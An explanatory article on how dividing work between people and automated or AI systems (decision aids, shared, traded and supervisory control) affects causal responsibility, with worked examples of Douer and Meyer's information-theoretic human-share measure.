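# Shared, Supervisory and High-Level Control: How Dividing Work Between People and Intelligent Systems Affects Who Is Causally Responsible

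## What do function allocation and causal responsibility mean?

Function allocation is the division of a task between a person and a machine. Causal responsibility is what a party contributed to an outcome, as distinct from its duties, the blame it deserves or the damages it owes. Engineers developed the first idea and lawyers and philosophers the second, mostly independently. The ideas are connected when a person makes decisions with a machine's help, because the division of work limits how much of the outcome the person can cause.

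Quality inspection is a simple case. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a Siemens electronics factory in which each worker looked at 200 photographs of products and approved or rejected each product. Beside each photograph, the worker saw a picture of a faultless product and a score from an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. A score near 0 meant the product was almost certainly defective, and a score near 100 meant it was almost certainly sound.

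Now suppose that a circuit board with a missing component gets a score of 90, the inspector approves it, and it goes out to a customer. The board would not have left the factory without the inspector's approval. But the inspector saw a misleading score, and might well have rejected the board without it. How much of the mistake did the inspector cause?

### The four functions

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes who does what by dividing the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function separately and to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The Siemens task divides as follows.

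| Function | Classifier | Inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Takes in the photograph | Looks at the photograph and the reference picture |
| Analysing it | Computes a score | Looks for missing, wrong or faulty components, and weighs the score |
| Choosing an action | No part | Decides to approve or reject |
| Carrying it out | No part | Enters the decision |

In many decision aids, the machine does the analysis and the person makes the choice. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give alarms in control rooms and recommendation systems as examples. The four functions also describe shared control, where the person's and the machine's inputs combine into one action or decision, and supervisory control, where the person sets goals, monitors and steps in only when necessary.

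The third row of the table gives the inspector the final choice, but the first row matters at least as much for causal responsibility. If the inspector saw only the score and not the photograph, they would still make the final choice, but they would have nothing to base it on except the classifier's analysis. They could only copy the score or depart from it at random. The photograph gives the inspector some independent grounds for disagreeing, but these may not be fully independent, since the classifier works from the same picture and poor light or a speck of dust could mislead both. Douer and Meyer's calculations assume that the person and the machine observe different, uncorrelated properties of the object, which is not quite true when both use the same photograph.

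Designers have long had methods for dividing tasks between people and machines. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory, names the Fitts list as one of the earliest. The list sets out what humans do better and what machines do better, and the designer assigns tasks to match. It treats the tasks as fixed, but Parasuraman and his co-authors point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, an inspector who is shown an automated score must now also judge when to believe it.

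### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, presents an older scheme that describes the division of work between person and computer on a single ten-level scale. At level 1 the person does everything unaided. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before acting. At level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. The Siemens inspector works at about level 4, if we read a low score as a suggestion to reject.

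The scale is useful for describing who may do what, but it does not determine who caused the outcome. In the Siemens experiment, one group of workers saw only the classifier's score, while the other also saw a heatmap marking where on the product the classifier had found signs of a defect. Workers in both groups made the final decision, so the level of automation was the same. Yet those with the heatmap caught 93.0% of the defective products on average, compared with 82.0% for those without it. They also overruled only 1.4% of the classifier's correct predictions, compared with 6.5% for the other group.

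Senoner and colleagues also ran the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. In the factory, workers who had only the classifier's score caught fewer defects than the 92.9% it would have caught alone. Under the same arrangement, the radiologists caught 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, against 71.4% for their classifier alone, but they also raised more false alarms. Both jobs were at level 4, so the level alone could not have predicted whether people would improve detection or make it worse.

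Two different levels can also give the person the same contribution. Douer and Meyer modelled two versions of a weapon system, one that fires only if the operator approves and one that fires unless the operator objects. The operator's calculated share in the outcome was the same in both, because the operator had the same information and made the final decision. Their model leaves out time, which matters here because an operator with two seconds to object is in a worse position than one whose silence keeps the weapon from firing.

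### Role, causal, legal and moral responsibility

A job description does not establish who caused an outcome, though everyday language makes the two easy to confuse. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated the meanings of "responsible" in a 1967 essay, "Varieties of Responsibility", which he reprinted the next year in his book *Punishment and Responsibility* (Gardner, 2008, *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*). He used the example of a sea captain, which Karin Boxer analyses in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone on board. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. The courts held him legally responsible, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. Doctors had also found him responsible for his actions, meaning that he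 was sane, which we can assume of a factory inspector.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's scheme to AI and state conditions for each kind.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The inspector has a duty to keep defective products from leaving the factory, even on days when every product is sound. Porter and colleagues ask whether such a duty is clear, suited to the context, achievable and compatible with the person's other duties. The duty in the Siemens task was achievable, at least in terms of time, because workers had 35 minutes for 200 images, or about ten seconds each, and typically took five. The classifier has a task but no duty, because it is not a legal person and, according to Porter and colleagues, not a moral agent either.

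Causal responsibility does not require a person. A storm can sink a ship, and a classifier can contribute to a faulty board being shipped. Porter and colleagues count a party as causally responsible if it was *a* cause, however minor, meaning that its conduct was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. For the faulty board, such a set might contain the missing component, the classifier's high score, the inspector's approval and the lack of any later check. The inspector was then a cause, as was whoever left the component out. The classifier was also a cause if the inspector would have rejected the board without the high score. This test is a sound way to identify causes, but it does not distinguish between large and small contributions. Douer and Meyer want to measure how much the person contributed compared with the machine, and this comparative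 sense is what connects causal responsibility to function allocation.

Legal responsibility means being liable to be punished or to pay compensation. If the board starts a fire, someone suing the inspector for negligence would have to show that the inspector owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the duty covered that kind of harm. An inspector who looked carefully and still missed the defect has helped to cause the fire without breaching that duty. Someone else may have to pay instead, such as the employer for an employee's negligence or the manufacturer for a defective product.

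On moral responsibility, Porter and colleagues distinguish being the author of an outcome from deserving blame for it. An author must have caused the outcome voluntarily and been able to foresee it. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty or a reasonable standard of care. An inspector who approves boards without looking easily meets these conditions, but one who was fooled by a hairline crack probably does not. Gardner, following the philosopher J. R. Lucas, objects that Hart's treatment relies too heavily on blame. People often ask who is responsible because they want an explanation from that person, and an inspector can explain that the score was high and nothing looked wrong.

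Porter and colleagues treat causing an outcome as necessary for legal liability and for moral authorship, but never sufficient for either. Accident investigators have reason to stress that it is not sufficient, because the word "cause" is associated with blame. NHS England advises patient safety investigators to avoid the word for that reason. This seems to go too far, since an investigator who cannot discuss causes will have trouble preventing the next incident.

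### Why control matters

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, argue that a party can be assigned causal responsibility only if it can control a system and its consequences. Hart's storm is a difficulty for this view because a storm controls nothing. Porter and colleagues accordingly treat control as a condition for moral responsibility and leave it out of their test for causes.

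The disagreement arises mostly because people are asking different questions. In Gardner's example, A hits B, who falls and knocks C over. B's body is certainly one of the causes of C's fall, but B did nothing and, as far as the explanation goes, "might as well have been a fridge". We can credit the result to B as a person only if B could have done something to change it. Douer and Meyer are interested in this kind of contribution, and their condition is reasonable for that purpose.

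Suppose the factory's conveyor belt sorts boards by score, and someone has forgotten to connect the inspector's buttons. The inspector examines each board and presses "approve" or "reject", but the belt still sorts every board by its score. The inspector performs the role conscientiously but contributes nothing to the outcome. If the buttons were connected but the photographs were hidden, the inspector could change where a board goes but could not separate good boards from bad ones. Useful control requires both a working button and enough information to use it well, and a person may have a duty while lacking either one.

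A person can have control over a decision without contributing to it. An inspector who always follows the classifier's score could overrule it on any board but never does, so someone who knew the scores could predict every decision. By contrast, even the Siemens workers who got only a score from the classifier overruled 86.4% of its wrong predictions. Radiologists in the same position overruled 57.7%, which suggests that a missing component is easier to spot unaided than a shadow on a lung.

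### Looking forward and looking back

Douer and Meyer distinguish between prospective and retrospective causal responsibility. Prospective responsibility is how much a person will contribute, on average, once a system is in place, which a manager would want to know about the inspectors before buying the classifier. Retrospective responsibility concerns who caused a particular failure, which an investigator would want to know when examining the faulty board. Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model measures prospective responsibility. It uses information theory to compute the person's expected share, averaged over all the cases that the person and the machine are likely to meet.

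The word "prospective" can mislead here, because philosophers use "prospective responsibility" to mean a duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term for the duties of a role, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses it for an obligation to guard against the harms that one's activities impose on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* likewise notes that "moral responsibility" in ordinary speech often means an obligation. An inspector can therefore have a heavy prospective responsibility in the philosophers' sense but very little in the engineers' sense.

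The Siemens figures allow a rough forward-looking estimate. Out of 1,000 defective products, the classifier alone would miss 71, while workers who saw only its score would miss 180. Even if all 71 of the classifier's misses also got past the workers, they would have approved at least 109 products that the classifier had correctly flagged. A manager who installed the score-only version should therefore expect workers to have overruled the classifier on most of the defects that escape. With heatmaps, workers would miss 70, and the same subtraction no longer shows that they overruled the classifier on any of them.

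The investigator cannot use any of this to assess the board that scored 90, which belongs to the minority of cases where the classifier was wrong and the inspector did not correct it. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) offers one way to handle single cases. It first separates outcomes that were inevitable, given the limits of both the person and the AI, from those that were avoidable. It then divides responsibility for the avoidable ones according to whether the system had flagged the case for a person or bypassed human intervention. To apply this to the faulty board, the investigator has to decide whether a reasonably attentive inspector could have spotted the missing component. To judge how much the score contributed to the error, the investigator must also know what this inspector would have done without seeing a score, which the factory's records do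 not show.

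## How do shared, supervisory and high-level control differ?

The Siemens classifier only advises the inspector, but many machines also act, such as cars that steer and surgical robots that cut bone. Engineers call the arrangement shared control when the person and the machine act at the same time, traded control when they take turns, and supervisory control when the person only watches. These arrangements differ in when each party acts and what the person contributes, so an investigator has to ask different questions about who caused the outcome.

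### Where the terms come from

Supervisory control began as a way to operate robots on the moon. A radio signal takes more than a second each way, so an operator on Earth sees the result of every movement late. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed giving the robot a computer that could make limited decisions under a person's supervision. The person would set intermediate goals and the robot would work out how to reach them.

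The alternatives to supervisory control worked poorly when signals were delayed. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, describes operators who move the robot's arm a little and then wait to see what happened. Feeding the robot's forces back to the operator's hand does not solve the problem, because a delayed push makes the arm harder to control. Supervisory control also proved useful without a delay, since a machine on the spot can react fast enough to avoid a collision when a distant operator cannot.

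In their 1978 report, which also contains the ten-level scale, Sheridan and Verplank distinguished two ways for a person and a computer to work on the same task. The person and computer share control if they work on it at the same time and trade control if they work on it at different times. The best-known example of traded control is an autopilot flying an aircraft for a while before the pilot takes over.

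The phrase "shared control" became popular much later, and engineers working on cars, wheelchairs and surgical robots used it in different ways. *A topology of shared control systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) found the phrase in 348 publications from 1966 to 1999 in the library of the engineering society IEEE, and in 2,078 from 2000 to 2016. Many of the studies did not define it.

### What counts as shared control

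Abbink and colleagues define shared control as a person and a robot interacting at the same time, in a cycle of perceiving and acting, to perform a changing task that either could perform alone in ideal circumstances.

Shared control requires the person and the system to take part at the same time, which rules out fully manual, fully automatic and traded control. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is a form of traded control. The driver's foot is off the pedal while the system works, and the system stops when the driver takes over.

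Shared control involves a cycle of perceiving and acting, so it excludes warnings and decision aids, which help the person perceive or judge the situation but do not act on it. When a lane-departure alarm sounds, the car keeps drifting unless the driver turns the wheel. For the same reason, the Siemens classifier is not part of a shared control system.

Abbink and colleagues make this exclusion even though they accept that a person and a robot can share a decision or a plan. Their example is a wheelchair that the user controls through brain signals. User and chair both influence the decision to turn, and the chair has to announce its chosen manoeuvre early enough for the user to overrule it. If the user does nothing, the chair goes ahead, whereas the classifier's score just stays on the screen if the factory inspector does nothing. A decision aid can therefore affect the outcome only by changing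 what the person does, while a shared controller can also affect it directly. An investigator who knows everything about the inspector's decision has already accounted for the classifier's influence, but one who knows everything about the wheelchair user's decision still has to account for the chair's direct effect.

The last condition is that either party could do the task alone. It rules out the stability systems of certain military aircraft, in which a computer makes rapid corrections because the aircraft are so unstable. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, explain that the pilot and computer are active at the same time but perform different tasks, and that the aircraft cannot fly if the computer fails.

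This condition is the least convincing of the set. Abbink and colleagues count exoskeletons and robotic prostheses as shared control, although some of the people who wear them could not do the task unaided. These cases meet the condition only if "under ideal circumstances" is read very loosely. But the condition is useful for comparing contributions. If either party could have done the task alone, we can ask what each would have done and how far the actual result departed from it. If neither could have, removing either one removes the whole result, so we learn little from the comparison about who contributed more.

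### Input mixing

One way to share control is to let a computer combine two commands into one. Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, give the usual formula for a single quantity such as speed or rate of turn:

u = a·u_human + (1 − a)·u_machine

Here u_human is the person's command, u_machine is the machine's, and u is the command the motors receive. The weight a ranges from 0 to 1. At 1 the person has full control, at 0 the machine does, and in between the motors receive a weighted average of the two commands.

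The weight determines whether the person can override the machine. In a wheelchair, for example, the joystick and the machine might both give commands from −1 for full left to 1 for full right. If the machine commands full left while the user pushes full right, the chair receives a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1, where a is the user's weight. The chair turns right only if a is greater than one half. With a weight of 0.4, the user can reduce a full left turn to a slight one but cannot turn the chair right.

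Abbink and colleagues state that input mixing gives the machine final authority over steering. This is correct when the user's weight is low or the machine can change it. A user whose weight is fixed above one half can still overrule the machine if both have the same range of commands. Selvaggio and colleagues reserve the term "shared autonomy" for systems that adjust the weight themselves, for example by inferring the person's goal. In such a system, the same push on the joystick can have a large effect at one moment and a small one the next.

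The value of a gives the person's authority when the two commands differ, not their share in the outcome. When both commands are the same, u is the same for every value of a.

With input mixing, the person usually can't feel what the machine is doing unless the designer adds feedback. Drivers may need a long time to adapt if the relation between the steering wheel and the tyres keeps changing. Sometimes designers hide the machine's activity on purpose. Abbink and colleagues describe experimental heart surgery in which a robot moves its instruments in time with the heartbeat while the surgeon works on an image of a heart that appears still. Surgeons would lose most of the benefit if they felt every correction.

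### Haptic shared control

In haptic shared control, the person and the machine both apply force to the same wheel, stick or pedal, and its position is the command. A haptic steering wheel is still directly linked to the tyres, but a motor pulls on it along with the driver.

For *Who's the Boss?* (2020), Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues built a driving simulator that works this way. A computer plans a path around the obstacles it has information about and calculates the best angle for the wheel. A motor pulls the wheel towards that angle, with more force the further away the wheel is and the longer the difference lasts. The computer makes a new plan every 0.3 seconds, starting from the wheel's actual position. A driver who resists the motor therefore changes the computer's next plan as well as the car's current path.

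When a driver and an automated system share control of the steering, the driver can feel through the wheel how the system is steering. They can override it by tightening their grip and stiffening their arms, or give way by relaxing while keeping their hands on the wheel. No button or single moment marks the transfer of control, which is convenient for the driver but makes it harder to establish later who was in control.

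A person can override the machine only if its motor is not too strong. Bhardwaj and colleagues designed their motor to resist movement about as much as a human driver does. Other designs use force more sparingly. With the RIO robotic arm for orthopaedic surgery, which Abbink and colleagues describe, the surgeon guides the cutting tool by hand and feels resistance only when the tool begins to leave the planned area. The machine therefore has a large effect on the cut, but only at the edges.

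Bhardwaj and colleagues compared their haptic wheel with two other schemes, Autopilot and Active Safety. In Autopilot, the driver pressed a button to take over from the machine or hand back control. In Active Safety, the machine took over when it predicted a collision. Both are traded control by Sheridan and Verplank's definition, although Bhardwaj and colleagues describe all three schemes as sharing control. Eleven people drove a course with ten obstacles per run, two of them invisible to the driver and another two invisible to the machine.

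The button worked worst when the machine missed an obstacle, and automatic takeover worked worst when the driver missed one. The haptic wheel gave the best results overall. The experiment was small and used a simple simulator at a constant 36 kilometres an hour, so it is weak evidence about real roads. The most interesting result for causal responsibility is that combining driver and machine sometimes led to collisions with obstacles that both could see. Two competent drivers can cause a collision together if, for instance, one steers left of an obstacle and the other steers right. Abbink and colleagues include this possibility in their account of shared control, in which the joint action can differ from what either party would have done alone.

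### What a supervisor does

The ROBODOC system does a similar job to the RIO arm, but the surgeon has a different role. Before the operation, the surgeon uses scans of the patient to choose an implant and decide where it should go. The robot then mills the bone to fit, while the surgeon watches and can abort but does not guide the cut by hand.

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) divides the supervisor's work into five tasks, which are easy to recognise in the operating theatre.

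- **Planning** is deciding what the machine should do and when it should stop. The surgeon chooses the implant and its position.
- **Teaching**, or instructing, is putting the plan into a form that the machine can carry out.
- **Monitoring** is watching whether the work is going well and making small adjustments to the settings while the machine carries on.
- **Intervening** is breaking into the automatic process to stop it, start another task or deal with an emergency. The surgeon aborts the milling.
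- **Learning** is using the experience to plan the next operation better.

A supervisor may adjust settings every few moments, but revises the instructions less often and learns from results over a much longer period. An unsuitable plan can therefore affect many operations before anyone changes it.

*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) adds a separate task, discovering that the machine has failed or finished, and a later list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) adds diagnosing problems. These additions are sensible because someone can watch a display without noticing a fault, or notice it without understanding what is wrong, and in either case they won't know that they should intervene.

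Sheridan and Hennessy also use "supervisory control" in a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, the computer uses its own sensors to check the effects of its actions and adjusts those actions accordingly. In the broad sense, the computer only has to turn the supervisor's commands into detailed actions, even without immediate feedback. The supervisor may be unable to tell which is happening, because they see and act only through the computer. But a computer that corrects itself responds to information the supervisor may never see, which makes it harder to trace a particular movement back to the supervisor's instructions.

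### Setting goals without watching

High-level control is the part of supervisory control in which the person decides what the machine should achieve and lets the machine determine how. It consists mainly of planning and teaching. A person can plan and teach without monitoring the machine, and can intervene without having set its goals. In Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example of supervision, a lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to stop the doors from closing. The operator has monitored and intervened but did not decide where the lift was going.

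A surgeon who chose the implant, started the robot and left the room would still have decided what shape the robot was to cut. They would have lost only the ability to correct the robot. People who give an AI agent a task and come back for the result are often in this position.

Sheridan and Hennessy compare a person supervising machines to a manager whose involvement depends on how intelligent the staff are. Capable staff need only general directions, which suggests why people stop monitoring as machines improve. But Sheridan and Hennessy also observe that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. A supervisor can therefore stop monitoring a machine that still needs it.

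How much a goal determines depends on where in the task the person sets it. Abbink and colleagues describe driving as a hierarchy in which the goals at each level come from the level above. At the strategic level, the destination leads to a series of manoeuvres, such as merging onto a motorway. At the tactical level, each manoeuvre leads to a target speed or distance. At the operational level, that target becomes a particular rate of turning or braking, and at the execution level, the wheel and pedals move. "High-level" is therefore relative. Setting the following distance for cruise control is high-level control of the pedals, but a small detail compared with choosing where to go.

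A passenger who asks an automated car to go to the airport is a cause of its arrival there, but that instruction explains very little about why the car scraped a particular kerb on the way. It would explain more if the passenger had also told the car to hurry or to use a narrow street. In Sheridan's account of telerobotics, the supervisor can give the machine constraints, assumptions and contingency plans along with the goal. A more detailed instruction leaves less for the machine to decide and makes the person a larger part of the explanation for what follows.

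### In the loop and on the loop

The terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" describe what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only if the person approves, while with a human on the loop, it acts unless the person stops it. These correspond to levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

If a person in the loop falls asleep, the action does not happen because it needs their approval, whereas an action supervised by a person on the loop goes ahead unless they stop it. The person on the loop can therefore contribute to an outcome by failing to intervene, if they had a real opportunity to do so. Some emergency braking systems leave no such opportunity because, as de Winter and colleagues note, they can activate by themselves and override the driver when time is short. A driver who cannot cancel the braking is not on the loop in any useful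 sense, even if the car has a button for it.

Control engineers also use "in the loop" in an older sense, to mean that a person takes part in the continuous cycle of sensing and correcting. A driver with a haptic steering wheel is in the loop in this sense but does not approve anything. An official who signs off each proposed drone strike is in the loop in the approval sense, and may never touch the controls. Confusing the two senses can make a person who only clicks "approve" seem to have much more influence over the details than they do.

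### Disagreements over the terms

Sheridan later departed from the 1978 distinction, describing the person in shared control as a supervisor for some variables and a direct controller for others, in a definition that Abbink and colleagues quote. Suppose a driver steers while cruise control manages the speed. This is shared control under the later definition, because the driver supervises the speed and controls the steering directly. Whether it is shared control under the 1978 definition depends on what counts as the task. Driver and machine share the task of driving, but they don't share the steering or the speed control.

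Mica Endsley and David Kaber, who studied levels of automation, defined shared control differently again. In their version, the person and the computer both suggest options, the person alone selects one, and both carry it out. Selvaggio and colleagues report a classification from remote robotics that is broader than any of these, in which shared control covers everything between direct control by the person and supervisory control.

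De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists use "shared control" for any arrangement in which the automation is imperfect and the person has a vital role. Many of these arrangements are really traded control, with the person monitoring while the machine does the work. The complaint is justified, and it matters because calling such an arrangement "shared" suggests that the person was acting on the outcome all along, when they may only have been watching.

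In *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) tried to organize the terms by the level of the task at which each kind of control takes place. They imagined two people carrying a table while a third tells them when to turn. The two carriers share control at the operational level, where they physically move the table. The third person influences the movement at the tactical level, and all three may have agreed on the destination at the strategic level. If a robot that can sense obstacles replaced one of the carriers, the person and the robot would share control in the same way.

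On this view, shared control starts at the operational level, and engineers can extend the idea to tactics and strategy if they say so. Person and machine can also share control at one level and trade it at another, or do both at the same level. Flemisch and colleagues mention a driving system with three modes. The driver has about 80% of the control in "Tight Rein", about 20% in "Loose Rein" and none in "Secured Rein". The driver and machine share control within the first two modes, and changing modes trades one division of control for another. The percentages describe how the designers distributed control, not how much of a particular journey the driver caused.

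Flemisch and colleagues also classify supervisory control as a special form of traded control. An earlier study, *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, describes it as control traded between person and computer. This fits a supervisor who takes over in an emergency and later hands control back. It fits less well when the supervisor changes a setting while the machine continues to work, which Sheridan and Hennessy count as ordinary monitoring. The person and the machine are then active at the same time on different levels of the task, rather than taking turns. It seems clearer to use "shared" and "traded" to describe timing and "supervisory" to describe the person's role, since a supervisor does not have to trade control with the machine.

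### Several arrangements in one car

A single car can combine these arrangements. For example, a driver may enter a destination and let the navigation system choose a route and change it when there is traffic. The driver has supervisory control of the route because they watch the map and can reject a detour. If a haptic steering wheel pulls gently towards the centre of the lane while the driver also steers, driver and machine share control of the steering. De Winter and colleagues point out that if the driver also uses adaptive cruise control, the speed is under traded control. If the car has a haptic accelerator pedal instead, driver and machine share control of the speed as well.

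Suppose the car leaves the motorway at the wrong exit and clips a barrier. The driver's part in taking the exit depends on the destination they entered and on whether they could have rejected the detour. Their part in hitting the barrier depends on how they and the motor were each pushing the wheel. If the car was also going too fast, their part in that depends on whether cruise control was on. An investigator would do better to ask who controlled the route, the steering and the speed separately, because no single answer covers all three.

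| Arrangement | Who acts when | What the person contributes | Causal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision aid (not shared control) | The machine advises, then the person acts | A choice | Would the person have chosen differently without the advice? |
| Shared control by input mixing | Both at once, and a computer combines their commands | A weighted command | How would the result have changed if the person had given a different command? |
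| Haptic shared control | Both at once, on the same wheel, stick or pedal | Force, or giving way | How hard was each pushing, and could the person have overpowered the machine? |
| Traded control | One at a time | Force or choices during their turn, and sometimes the decision to switch | Who had control when the outcome could still have changed, and who started the last switch? |
| Supervisory control | The machine acts while the person watches and sometimes steps in | Goals, corrections or a failure to intervene | Could the person have noticed the problem and corrected it in time? |
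| High-level control without monitoring | The person sets a goal, then the machine acts alone | A goal and any constraints | Did the outcome follow from the goal or from the machine's choice of means? |
| Human in the loop | The machine proposes and waits for approval | A choice to approve or refuse | Did the person have the information to recognise a bad proposal? |
| Human on the loop | The machine goes ahead unless the person stops it | A veto or a failure to intervene | Did the person have enough time and information to stop it? |

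## How can the human's share in the outcomes be measured?

Douer and Meyer's ResQu model expresses the human share as a number from 0 to 1. The share is 0 if an observer who knew everything the machine detected, calculated and chose could predict every outcome, and 1 if that knowledge wouldn't help the observer predict outcomes at all. Most arrangements fall in between, and Douer and Meyer use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, to calculate the share.

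### The variables

Douer and Meyer took the four functions from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens and defined two variables for each, one for the machine and one for the person. Suppose a bank has a system that recommends whether to grant each loan and a reviewer who makes the final decision. Neither can be sure whether an applicant will repay, because people who repay and people who default often have similar incomes and credit records.

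| Function | Machine | Person | In the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Y₁ … Yₘ | X₁ … Xₘ | The system takes in the credit record, and the reviewer reads the applicant's letter |
| Analysing it | Yₐ | Xₐ | Each arrives at a probability that the applicant will repay |
| Choosing an action | Yₛ | Xₛ | The system recommends yes or no, and the reviewer decides yes or no |
| Carrying it out | Z | Z | The bank grants or refuses the loan |

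The last row has a single variable because the bank either grants the loan or doesn't. Here Z always matches the reviewer's decision, but in other designs it can match the machine's choice or combine the two. Information can also cross between the columns. For example, the reviewer sees the recommendation, so Yₛ affects Xₐ.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain something is, in bits. For a variable X whose possible values have probabilities p(x), it is

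H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If the reviewer approves half of all applications, the next decision is as hard for an outsider to predict as a coin toss, and the entropy is 1 bit. If the reviewer approves 90%, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because an outsider who always guessed "yes" would usually be right. If the reviewer approves everything, the entropy is zero.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose the reviewer approves half the applications and always follows the system. An outsider who sees the recommendations can then predict every decision, so the conditional entropy is zero. If the decisions are unrelated to the recommendations, seeing the recommendations doesn't help the outsider predict the decisions, and the conditional entropy is one full bit.

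### The formula

The human share is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's variables are known, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Theil's uncertainty coefficient, an existing statistical measure, is the proportion of the uncertainty about one variable that is removed by knowing another. The human share is a similar measure, but it is the proportion that remains. It is undefined if the outcome never varies, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

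The formula becomes simpler when a person decides after seeing a recommendation. Z is then the same as the person's choice, which Douer and Meyer call X, and they represent the machine by its recommendation, Y:

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X), where H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

H(X,Y) is the joint entropy, the uncertainty about the pair of answers taken together. This short version can give a slightly higher share than the full one. For example, the bank's system might calculate a detailed credit score before recommending yes or no. That score could help an outsider predict the reviewer's decision even if the reviewer never saw it, because the score and the decision both depend on the applicant's finances.

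Anyone calculating the share should take the formula from the original paper on the model, because Douer and Meyer's 2019 paper on experiments with it misprints the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X). The mistake is easy to miss because it doesn't change the result when the person approves as often as the system recommends approval. But suppose the system recommends refusing half the applications, and the reviewer refuses one in ten of those and approves all the others. The correct formula gives a human share of 82%, while the misprinted one gives 331%.

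### A worked example

Suppose the system recommends approving half of the applications, and the reviewer follows 90% of its recommendations to approve and 90% of its recommendations to reject. Out of 100 applications, the reviewer approves 45 of the 50 that the system recommends approving and 5 of the 50 that it recommends rejecting.

1. The system says yes half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit.
2. The reviewer approves 45 + 5 = 50 applications, so H(X) is also 1 bit.
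3. The four combinations of answers have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, so H(X,Y) is 1.47 bits.
4. H(X|Y) is 1.47 − 1 = 0.47 bits.
5. The human share is 0.47 / 1, or 47%.

The same steps give the share for other rates of agreement.

| Reviewer agrees with the system | Human share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 100% |

The share rises much faster than the rate of disagreement. A reviewer who overrules one recommendation in ten has a share of 47%, because the outsider doesn't know which recommendations the reviewer will overrule, so every decision is somewhat uncertain. The figure therefore does not mean that the reviewer determined 47 decisions out of 100.

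If agreement falls below 50%, the share goes down again. A reviewer who always does the opposite of what the system recommends has a share of zero, because the recommendation still predicts every decision.

### The coin-flip objection

A reviewer who decides by flipping a coin agrees with the system half the time and gets a share of 100%, while one who studies every application and always ends up agreeing gets zero. The first reviewer is not doing the better job, because the share has little to do with good judgement. Suppose, for example, that half of all applicants would repay, and that the system correctly classifies 90% of those who would and 90% of those who would not.

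| Reviewer | Agreement | Human share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies every application and always agrees | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Overrules all of the system's mistakes and nothing else | 90% | 47% | 100% |
| Overrules the same number of correct recommendations | 90% | 47% | 80% |
| Never sees the recommendation, but is right 90% of the time | 82% | 68% | 90% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 100% | 50% |

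The second and third reviewers both have a share of 47%, although the second corrects every mistake and the third only adds new ones. Something similar happened in Douer and Meyer's experiments, in which students sorted rectangles into long and short ones with a system's help. Students who were poor at the task but had an accurate system had an average share of 46%, compared with the 12% they would have had if they had made the best use of the system. They would have sorted the rectangles better by copying the system's answers.

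The share measures the person's independent influence on the action, not how well they judged or how much harm followed. In the bank example, Z is whether the loan is granted, not whether the borrower later defaults. The formula also gives every decision the same weight, whatever the stakes. If an operator vetoes one in every thousand of a machine's proposals, and each veto prevents a disaster, the operator's share is still only about 1%.

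The fourth reviewer in the table poses a more serious problem for a measure of causal responsibility. This reviewer never sees the recommendation, so the system has no influence on the decision and the human share should be 100%. The formula gives 68%, because the system and the reviewer are both usually right and therefore often agree. It cannot distinguish a reviewer who defers to the system from one who reaches the same answer independently, so it counts even independent agreement towards the system's share.

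The measure can also overstate the human's share. Douer and Meyer assume that no information is lost or distorted between the person, the machine and the outcome, so any remaining uncertainty must come from the person. If a faulty button reversed one in ten decisions at random, a reviewer who always tried to follow the system would still get a share of 47%.

In the paper on their experiments, Douer and Meyer emphasize that the model describes human involvement and does not recommend a particular level. They note that giving people a larger share may mean making less use of a capable machine. Douer and Meyer (2023) later added a separate measure of how reasonable a person's choice was, in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. This is a good answer to the complaint that the share rewards bad judgement, since the share was never meant to measure the quality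 of judgement.

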